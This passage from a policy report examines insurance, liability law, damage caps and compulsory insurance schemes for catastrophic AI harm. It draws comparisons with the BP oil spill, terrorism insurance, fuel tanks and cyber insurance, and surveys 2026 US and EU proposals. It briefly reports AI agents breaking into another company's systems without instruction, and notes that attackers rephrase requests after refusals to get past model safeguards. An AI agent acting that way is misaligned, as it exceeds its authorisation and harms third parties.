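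BP announced within weeks that it would not rely on the cap. It gave up less than this suggests, because the cap does not limit fines or protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and in 2014 a judge found BP grossly negligent. Under pressure from President Obama, BP agreed in June 2010 to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. In 2015 it settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, mostly payable over many years.

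In 2016 BP estimated the total cost of the Deepwater Horizon spill at $61.6 billion before tax and about $44 billion after tax. Governments bore the difference, more than a quarter of the total, as lost tax revenue. The US government's rate values 5,000 deaths at $68.5 billion, so at least one company has had a pre-tax loss about as large as the one in this report's opening example.

BP had hardly any outside insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith explained in a 1993 study that BP had deliberately stopped insuring its biggest risks because insurers could cover little compared with what the company could pay itself. It continued to insure smaller risks, partly because insurers were good at handling claims. With so little insurance for the spill, BP had to suspend its dividend and sell about $38 billion of oil fields and other assets. It also recovered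 $4 billion from Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well and at first refused to pay because it blamed BP's recklessness.

BP's acceptance of the risk of a disaster like the Deepwater Horizon spill made sense, at least financially. BP earned about $16.6 billion in profit in 2009, and it could sell oil fields elsewhere that were worth as much after the spill as before it. Among AI developers, Alphabet and Microsoft are most like BP, while Anthropic would be trying to sell assets that an AI disaster had just made less valuable.

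The victims were also lucky that such a large company had drilled the well. The Act required offshore operators to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, so a company with $2 billion could legally have drilled the same well, and it would have gone bankrupt before the oil stopped flowing. After the spill, some senators proposed raising the cap to $10 billion. Opponents replied that only the largest oil companies could bear that much liability. Shavell has the same worry about asset requirements, that they shut out firms with worthwhile projects. Congress did not change the cap, and by 2023 inflation adjustments had raised it to only about $168 million.

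### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that, and then both insurers and reinsurers began to exclude terrorism from their coverage. Lenders often won't finance a building that its owner can't insure, so Congress feared that construction would stall. In 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance.

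The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, though businesses can refuse it. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, and insured losses that year exceed $200 million, the government shares the cost:

- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before in the types of insurance that the scheme covers.
- The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses.
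- Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay any more.

Suppose an insurer collects $10 billion in eligible premiums and owes $12 billion in claims after an attack. It pays the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $10 billion, for a total of $4 billion. The government pays the other $8 billion.

The government may then recover its money through a surcharge on business insurance, which even customers who declined terrorism cover would have to pay. If an attack caused $40 billion of insured losses and the government paid $15 billion, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of its payment, or $21 billion. For large enough attacks, some or all of the recovery is at the Treasury Secretary's discretion.

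Congress meant the federal terrorism insurance program to last three years while insurers built a private replacement, but has renewed it four times. The current version expires at the end of 2027. The Senate voted on 28 September 2026 to extend the program to 2034, but its bill differed from the one the House passed in June (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) finds that efforts to develop a lasting private alternative have had little apparent success.

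When the scheme lapsed for 12 days at the turn of 2015, insurers' standby exclusions took effect automatically. Terrorism cover became effectively unavailable in business policies nationwide, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, in which Senator Crapo's office promoted the latest renewal. The lapse may not prove that private insurers can't cover terrorism. The government charges them nothing in advance for its promise, so they have little reason to build a replacement that would cost them money.

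However, private insurers have taken on much more of the risk. Total eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so the industry's deductibles add up to about $65 billion. If losses as large as those of September 2001 fell evenly on every insurer, the government would pay nothing. But real attacks are concentrated in a few places and hit some insurers much harder than others, so the government would probably pay something.

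The US terrorism insurance backstop has never paid a claim, because no Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack. Insurers collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. The backstop has kept cover available and construction going, but we can't tell from its record how well it would work in a disaster.

The scheme would also be a poor fit for the AI disaster in the opening example. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on roughly the same terms as the rest of a policy, so a policy that excludes all biological harm can exclude a biological attack as well. (Workers' compensation is an exception, because state law forbids such exclusions.) The scheme leaves out health and life insurance. It also covers only attacks by people trying to coerce the public or the government, so it would not cover harm caused by a murderer with no political aim or by an AI system acting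 without human direction.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank, told the Treasury that the terrorism insurance scheme does not suit cyber risk and asked for a separate federal reinsurance programme. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann also questions whether a scheme designed for physical attacks could handle catastrophic cyberterrorism.

One part of the scheme may be useful even without a disaster. The Treasury makes insurers estimate what they would pay after a hypothetical attack. The 2026 exercise was set in Ashburn, the centre of Virginia's data-centre industry, and included cyber losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for severe AI risks.

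### Fuel tanks in Michigan

These histories show who paid, but a single disaster can't show whether insurance made anyone more careful beforehand. To find that out, economists need to compare many similar firms or people with different kinds of insurance. Underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations came close to allowing such a comparison.

In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that paid for clean-ups and charged every station the same, regardless of the age or condition of its tanks. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax. Michigan closed its fund, and station owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

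*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual stations over 14 years and compared the change in Michigan with the change in neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the others. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000 per leak. The private insurers' lower prices encouraged owners to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

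The comparison is not skewed by careful owners choosing private insurance, because the state fund was a better deal for everyone while it lasted. Michigan is also unlikely to have switched because it expected fewer leaks, since the evidence at the time suggested that its leak problem would be worse than other states'. Leaks were falling everywhere as owners prepared for a 1998 federal deadline for rust-proofing, but comparing states removes that trend as long as it was similar in each.

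Other doubts are harder to resolve. Only Michigan switched, so any other change there at the same time could explain part of the fall. Owners whose premiums rise after a claim also have more reason to hide leaks than owners covered by a state fund, although the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day. And if owners rushed to report old leaks before the Michigan fund closed, the later figures would overstate the improvement.

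The study is good evidence for Shavell's conclusion that a premium which falls with care works much better than a flat one. It is weaker evidence for what Trout calls a net regulatory effect, which requires insurance to do better than liability alone, because every station in the study had some form of cover. The companion study *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) is more relevant to that comparison. It finds that small firms can escape fines for leaks by going bankrupt, and that insurance can lead to the right amount of care where fines don't.

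### Cars and road deaths

By contrast, car insurance seems to have increased road deaths. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%. They also found that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents they cause, raised deaths by about 6%.

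Comparing states directly would be misleading, because dangerous roads may lead people to buy insurance. Cohen and Dehejia therefore looked only at changes in insurance that came from the new laws. This method assumes that the laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured, so it fails if states that passed them also changed speed limits or policing in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for.

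The size of the first result is also hard to believe. If uninsured drivers cause deaths at the average rate, 1% of drivers cause 1% of deaths, so newly insured drivers would have to become three times as dangerous for total deaths to rise by 2%. They may have been worse drivers than average to begin with, which would make the necessary change smaller but still large. Earlier work by David Loughran at the research organisation RAND found no clear effect of no-fault laws on deaths.

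The direction of the effect is at least plausible. An insurer can see a driver's age and past accidents but not whether he is speeding, and in Shavell's model, compulsory insurance can reduce care that the insurer can't see. The policies also cover harm to other people, the kind that matters in an AI catastrophe. But drivers risk their own lives too, and if insurance makes even them less careful, it might do more damage where the person taking the risk is not in danger.

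### Cyber insurance

Computer security is more like AI safety than petrol stations or cars are, because the attackers are intelligent and the technology keeps changing. Cyber insurers had trouble making their customers safer because they had poor data about which precautions worked, and a customer who disliked one insurer's demands could go to another. Schwarcz and Wolff, the critics of cyber insurers whom CSIS cites, argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that AI insurers would have similar trouble.

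Cyber insurance may even have made it harder to learn from attacks. In earlier interviews with more than 60 lawyers, insurers and security investigators, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often steered customers to a lawyer first after a breach. The lawyer, worried about lawsuits, sometimes told the investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements. An AI developer with the same kind of policy might have the same reason to avoid writing down why its safeguards failed.

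This research has no equivalent of the 20% fall in leaks, because interviews can show how insurers behave but not how secure their customers would have been without insurance. Losses from hacking have grown, but attackers have also become more capable, so the growth does not prove that insurers failed. Some insurers did become stricter, but only after heavy ransomware losses around 2020. Many began to refuse cover to companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password, which is the kind of pressure Trout hopes for.

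The three sets of results are consistent with each other if an insurer's influence depends on what it can check. Insurers can easily verify a tank's age and material, which predict leaks well, but they usually can't see how a driver behaves. Cyber insurers can verify that a company uses a particular login system, but they know much less about whether it will stop the next attack. AI insurers would at first know even less about whether a safeguard works.

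### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A reactor contains a fixed amount of fuel, and contamination from an accident usually weakens with distance. The harm from Fukushima was enormous, but people could escape most of it by leaving, and everybody knew which plant was responsible. An AI model is a file, so someone who steals it can run copies in several countries at once. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Reddy adds that courts can easily trace harm to a reactor failure, while a model may be one of several contributors to a biological attack. Weil and Arnold are more optimistic about tracing AI harms, but even they would presumably find it harder than tracing radiation.

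Insurers also have less experience with AI than with fuel tanks or nuclear reactors. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2010 that 6,300 new fuel leaks occurred each year, so a tank insurer could learn from thousands of claims. Nuclear insurers have had far fewer serious accidents to study, but reactor designs change slowly and engineers understand how they can fail. AI insurers lack both a large record of claims and comparable engineering knowledge.

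The risk of deliberate misuse does not fully distinguish AI from nuclear power, where private insurers sometimes cover intentional harm. According to the NRC, the Price-Anderson scheme covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. But a nuclear saboteur has to get past armed guards at one of a few dozen sites, while people who want to misuse an AI model can try from anywhere, change their wording after every refusal and share the version that works.

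A pool of AI developers would also be much smaller than the nuclear pool. If five developers had to raise the same retrospective premiums as 95 reactors, each would owe 19 times as much as the owner of one reactor, or about $3 billion. The richest could afford it, but they would owe it just as customers and regulators were asking whether their models had the same flaw. Japan's utilities were in that position in 2012, but their government was willing to advance the money.

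How quickly AI changes may be the hardest difference to overcome. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of a new design at the end of 2022, and the NRC was still reviewing it more than two years later. Once a reactor is approved, an insurer can expect it to work in much the same way for decades. OpenAI, by contrast, had to add always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra's safety documents less than four weeks after releasing the model. An insurer that had inspected the model on the day of release and sold a one-year policy would have been relying on an incomplete inspection for the last eleven months.

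## Liability law, damage caps and liability shields for AI developers

An insurer pays liability claims only when the developer legally owes money, however well it has inspected that developer. Under current US law, the developer in the opening example might owe nothing to the families of the 5,000 people who died.

### What an injured stranger must prove

Most injury claims in the United States fall under state tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. A third party who sues an AI developer for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates.

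Law professor Ryan Calo expects victims to have to prove carelessness, because courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But it is unclear what counts as reasonable care for a technology this new. A developer would probably answer that it did what its competitors did, which helps but isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied them.

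The alternative is a product liability claim, which bystanders can bring as well as customers. The victim argues that the model had a defective design or came without an adequate warning. In many states, a victim who claims a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, even though lawyers often call this strict liability. For an AI model, that might mean showing that a better filter would have stopped the attacker without making the model much less useful. A rival's model that refused the same request would be good evidence.

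Courts are still deciding whether an AI system is a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge treated the app as a product and let her product liability claim proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. In December, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet ruled on liability in the chatbot cases. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. By August, Axios reports, OpenAI alone faced a dozen lawsuits.

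Liability law also leaves much of the loss uncompensated. American courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial harm, such as a shop's lost sales when a cyberattack closes its bank. In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, most of the trillions of dollars in lost economic output could not be claimed, even from a developer rich enough to pay.

### When a user acted in between

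Causation has two parts, and deliberate misuse makes both hard to prove. The victim must first show that the harm probably would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the evidence suggests the attackers had a 60% chance of succeeding without the model, the victim loses, because the model probably made no difference. If the figure is 40%, the victim can recover full damages. A developer whose model adds only a little to what attackers could get elsewhere might therefore never have to pay, even if the model makes an attack somewhat more likely every year.

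Victims must also prove proximate cause, meaning that the harm was closely enough connected to the developer's conduct for the law to hold the developer responsible. Someone else's crime can break that connection. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, partly because the company could not reasonably have foreseen the crime. The next year, another appeals court rejected a claim over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The building's owner had argued that fertiliser makers should have used a formula that was harder to detonate.

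An AI developer would find it harder to call an attack unforeseeable, because it tests its models for this kind of misuse and publishes the results, and California's SB 53 requires it to assess the danger. A court could still decide that the attacker should bear the blame. The Institute for Law & AI has told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse.

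Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University, and now wants a law that would make companies pay fines and compensate victims when their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. His push for a new law suggests he thinks existing laws are too weak.

### When an agent acted on its own

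If nobody told an AI agent to do harm, nobody has committed a crime. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under current law (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Nobody would be liable if everyone involved took reasonable care, but a victim could still sue a developer that was careless in testing or containing the agent.

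OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The known theft was fairly harmless, mostly answers to a test. If a developer can take nearly a week to recognise its own agents' actions, a victim without access to the developer's records could take much longer to identify who was responsible.

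Responsibility may also fall on several companies. A business might build an agent on one company's model, run it on another's computers and let a customer give it instructions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) that the law has not settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

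Companies can't easily avoid liability by blaming their AI systems. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* California's AB 316 also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that they took ordinary care, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

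Courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developing frontier AI belongs in this category, along with blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Porcaro also wants courts to treat advanced AI this way. But the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law limits the category to activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. An escaped agent might fit that description, but an attack with an AI-designed weapon fits it less well because the attacker was not taking care.

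### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Constantin (2026) observes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen the product liability that some US officials recommend.

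Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

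The directive also drops a provision of the 1985 version that let countries cap a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. Germany set its cap at €85 million, which would cover about seven deaths at the US government's figure of $13.7 million per death.

The directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses, so a bank couldn't recover money it lost in a cyberattack. A company can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The old rules still apply to products put on the market before 9 December, probably including GPT-6 Astra unless OpenAI modifies it substantially. If an attacker manipulated a model into giving dangerous help, courts would have to decide whether the model was less safe than the public could expect.

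The European Commission had proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing for carelessness under national law by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own law. In June 2026, for instance, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

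### Statutory penalties and a billion-dollar harm

American frontier AI laws don't fill the gap. Their penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 and $3 million under New York's RAISE Act, and go to the state. New York's legislators originally passed a maximum of $30 million. Neither law gives victims a right to sue.

Even a $3 million penalty is only 0.3% of the $1 billion in property damage that both laws treat as catastrophic. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes.

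SB 53's fines may not even be large enough to make developers report honestly. Reporting a serious incident to California could give victims evidence. If that raised the chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit by 0.2 percentage points, the expected cost would be $2 million, twice the maximum fine for not reporting. A developer could lose far more in court if a cover-up were discovered, but that deterrent comes from tort law rather than SB 53.

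### The American dispute of 2026

In September 2026, after several AI researchers warned of extinction and Amodei called for a slowdown, the Trump administration argued that lawsuits were a better answer than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI companies of warning that they might destroy the world while asking for a "liability shield", which he refused to give them (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wanted product liability rather than government approval to discipline developers.

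This position depends on courts being willing to hold developers liable, and the administration has not consistently supported that. A White House framework from the spring recommended that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability (The Fulcrum). Under that rule, the families in the opening example would have no claim. The White House's Super Intelligence Force warned companies on 9 October to disclose incidents and repair the harm. It has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such limits could encourage reporting and need not affect victims' lawsuits.

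Several proposals in Congress would make lawsuits easier:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court. Courts could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that usually results from one, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes. But the text on congress.wiki requires claimants who allege a careless design to prove proximate cause, so the fertiliser defence would survive.
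- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would have to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc, and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

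Democrats will control Congress from January and plan AI bills on company liability, testing and consumer protection (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). President Trump could veto the bills.

The Future of Life Institute goes further than Trahan for the worst disasters. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that reaches at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill adds up harm over any 12-month period, so ten incidents in that time that each killed 40 people would qualify, although they fall outside California's definition of catastrophe. A developer that publishes its model's weights would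 remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, and could not make its business customers cover its losses.

Other bills would free developers from liability. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, proposed to shield a frontier developer from liability for mass casualties or billion-dollar damage if it had published its safety protocol and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower shield for AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, with an exception for reckless or wilful conduct (NBC News).

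Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, relies on prevention. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and outside evaluators would review models regularly. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, mentions no cap, shield or new right to sue. According to The Next Web, the draft would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite wording that it called "not precise enough". The final wording could matter a great deal to victims, since most tort law is state law. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported that Anthropic again asked for mandatory checks on AI when it delayed its next training run on 30 November.

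### Arguments for a cap or a shield

The most persuasive argument for limiting liability is that developers capture only part of the good their models do. In the example from the section on economic models, a model earns its developer $300 million a year and causes $1 billion of expected harm. If the public also gained $5 billion a year from better medicine and cheaper services, the model's benefits would exceed its expected harm. A developer that was fully liable and able to pay for all the harm would still not release it, because its expected liability would exceed its profit. With a $10 billion cap, its expected liability would fall to $20 million a year and it would release the model.

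The same cap would also give the developer almost no reason to make the model safer. A public subsidy could reward the developer for the $5 billion of benefits without weakening its incentive to improve safety, though taxpayers would pay for it. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the public gains much less than $5 billion from this one.

Law professor Kevin Frazier worries that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes this argument and disputes it. Small companies do find it harder to defend many lawsuits, but they have the advantage in a catastrophe, because a start-up with $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, while Alphabet could lose hundreds of billions.

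A cap on a developer's liability would do less to make insurance affordable than supporters hope, because policy limits already protect the insurer. An insurer that has sold $500 million of cover pays at most $500 million, whether a court can award $10 billion or $500 billion. The cap therefore mainly protects the developer's shareholders. A shield could lower premiums more by reducing the number of successful claims, but the insurance would then also pay fewer victims.

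A liability cap is better for victims if it comes with a guaranteed fund, as in American nuclear law. If a developer had $5 billion, victims of a $50 billion disaster would recover at most a tenth of their losses, possibly after years in bankruptcy court. A $20 billion cap with $20 billion set aside would pay them four times as much, and sooner. If the developer had $200 billion, the same arrangement could leave them with $30 billion less than they would recover without a cap. The benefit to victims comes from the guaranteed money, which a legislature could require without a cap, although companies would be less likely to agree.

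A liability shield might make companies more open. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) presents immunity as a "carrot" in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, because a company that doesn't fear lawsuits can be frank about its mistakes. Weil and Arnold reply that transparency and third-party checks are light measures, and that removing liability in return for them would be historically unusual. A careful developer can already use its compliance as evidence in a negligence case.

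### Testing the rules on a $500 billion disaster

The table uses the earlier example, in which a $400 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It compares a developer that has $50 billion with one that has $500 billion, and assumes that victims win every case and that no other creditors compete with them.

| Rule | Yearly value of the safeguard to the $50 billion developer | Yearly value to the $500 billion developer | Most that victims could collect from each |
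|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cap | $50 million | $500 million | $50 billion / $500 billion |
| Cap of $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $50 billion / $100 billion |
| Cap of $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 billion / $10 billion |
| Shield for publishing reports | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing / nothing |

Only the richer developer would buy the safeguard, and only if its liability were uncapped. The $100 billion cap does not affect the poorer developer, because it could never have paid that much. Caps therefore weaken safety incentives most for the few companies that could pay for a disaster.

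A shield can do better if a developer has to install the safeguard to earn it, because it then works like the negligence rule in the section on economic models. A developer with $250 billion, somewhat more than Anthropic had after its share sale, would skip the safeguard under strict liability but install it to earn the shield. But victims would get nothing if the remaining 0.1% risk led to a catastrophe, and the government would have to know which safeguard to require. A shield conditioned on publishing a report, as in the Illinois bill, would not give developers this incentive to install the safeguard.

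### Arguments for full liability

Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, because both make a company pay in proportion to the harm it does and let it find the cheapest precaution. A regulator must persuade people that a risk is real before it can impose costs, whereas liability costs a company money only if the harm happens. A developer that sincerely thinks its model is safe should therefore have little objection to liability. But liability won't make an overconfident developer more careful, since the developer expects never to pay.

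Victims' lack of information is a good reason to stop requiring them to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute argues that they can't prove it because the evidence about design and training is inside a few companies' laboratories. In the United States, plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents if their claim survives the first stage, so they may still be able to get some of that evidence. Law professor Anat Lior adds, in the Axios article, that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That would help less after a biological attack, because even a good filter sometimes fails. Strict liability would spare victims' families an expensive dispute over how good the filter should have been, but they would still have to connect the model to the attack.

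Weil and Arnold accept that broad liability can produce too many lawsuits where injuries are common even with good care, as in medicine. They think this problem matters least for extreme harms, because the events that trigger such claims are rare and clear.

However, strict liability doesn't increase what a developer can pay. The Future of Life Institute itself says a failure could be too large for any insurer to absorb, but its summary lists no requirement that developers hold insurance or assets. The bill would help somewhat by making each frontier developer in a model's chain of development liable for the whole loss. If a start-up with $2 billion adapted a model from a company with $200 billion and the adapted model caused a $50 billion disaster, victims could collect the full amount from the richer company.

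### Making developers pay after near misses

Bessent defended liability by citing warnings of extinction, but no one could sue after extinction. Liability for a disaster too large to pay for could still work if courts charged developers beforehand, when smaller accidents showed that they were running the risk. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. In a 2024 paper, he proposes adding punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents that come from the same danger.

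Suppose the $50 billion developer's model causes 100 accidents of $100 million each for every $500 billion disaster, and that without the safeguard a small accident happens about once every five years. The developer could not pay $450 billion of the loss from a disaster, so a court would add a hundredth of that, $4.5 billion, to the damages for each small accident. If the safeguard halves the number of small accidents as well as the risk of a disaster, it saves the developer about $510 million a year, ten times what it would be worth under ordinary strict liability, so the developer buys it.

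Current law would make this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, a court could add only $900 million, and the safeguard would be worth about $150 million a year to the developer, too little for it to buy the safeguard. A jury would also have to estimate the chance that a small accident would have become a catastrophe, which insurers and safety researchers can't do reliably. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, there is no earlier case in which a court could charge the developer.

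## Designs for compulsory insurance, shared pools and state cover

Compulsory insurance would get around that difficulty because a developer would pay the premium every year, even before anything went wrong. Legislators would have to decide how much cover to require, who could provide it and who would pay for losses above it. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ mainly in whether the money at risk belongs to a specialist insurer, rival developers, bond investors or taxpayers.

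### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout compares two possible laws and expects one of them to fail. That law would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm and would let insurers write in exclusions. Trout expects that insurers would compete on price, learn the size of the risk only from claims, and exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would use their own captive insurers.

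His preferred law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier, and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude biological or nuclear attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or failures that spread among AI agents. The insurer would need a rating of A or better from AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, and could not be a captive, an insurer owned by the companies it covers.

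Nobody sells such a policy today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few of them would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects no offers much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year.

Trout therefore proposes that the government press the industry to create an insurer. Developers could form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members. If they didn't, regulators could make insurance companies join a joint underwriting association, which shares a risk that none of them wants to insure alone. He expects the association to charge more than a mutual and spend less on preventing accidents. Either body would probably have a monopoly, so a developer could not escape its demands by switching insurers.

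Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani argued for the mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist and Dattani founded and which could profit from compulsory AI insurance. They complain that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so experts never investigate what went wrong. In their mutual, members would review each other's incidents, enforce common standards and pay jointly for safety research.

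Trout and colleagues think that commercial insurers and reinsurers could not supply most of the mutual's money, so the members would have to. If five equal members share a $2 billion claim, each pays $400 million, including the four that did nothing wrong. Those four therefore have a reason to scrutinize the fifth. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout compares this with fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any one owner does.

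The price of this insurance would do little to encourage safeguards against the worst disasters. In the running example, a $400 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. That lowers the expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $2 million a year, so no insurer would offer a discount close to the safeguard's cost. The payout would also cover only about 146 deaths at the official value per life.

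The mandate's effect therefore depends on whether the insurer will refuse cover, and a mutual would have to refuse its own owners, each of which may want to release a risky model next year. Trout's main protection against lenient underwriting is the AM Best rating, which an insurer could lose by charging dangerous customers too little.

He also warns that a monopoly insurer could hold safety back under a negligence rule. Courts tend to judge care by industry norms. If one member's better safeguard became the norm, the other members would look careless, so the insurer might prefer a low standard. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not a member was careless, so it gains only from fewer accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accordingly proposed compulsory insurance alongside strict but limited liability for developers. Victims could sue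 only the developer, as in nuclear law. The rule would cover events that caused a catastrophe and events that easily could have.

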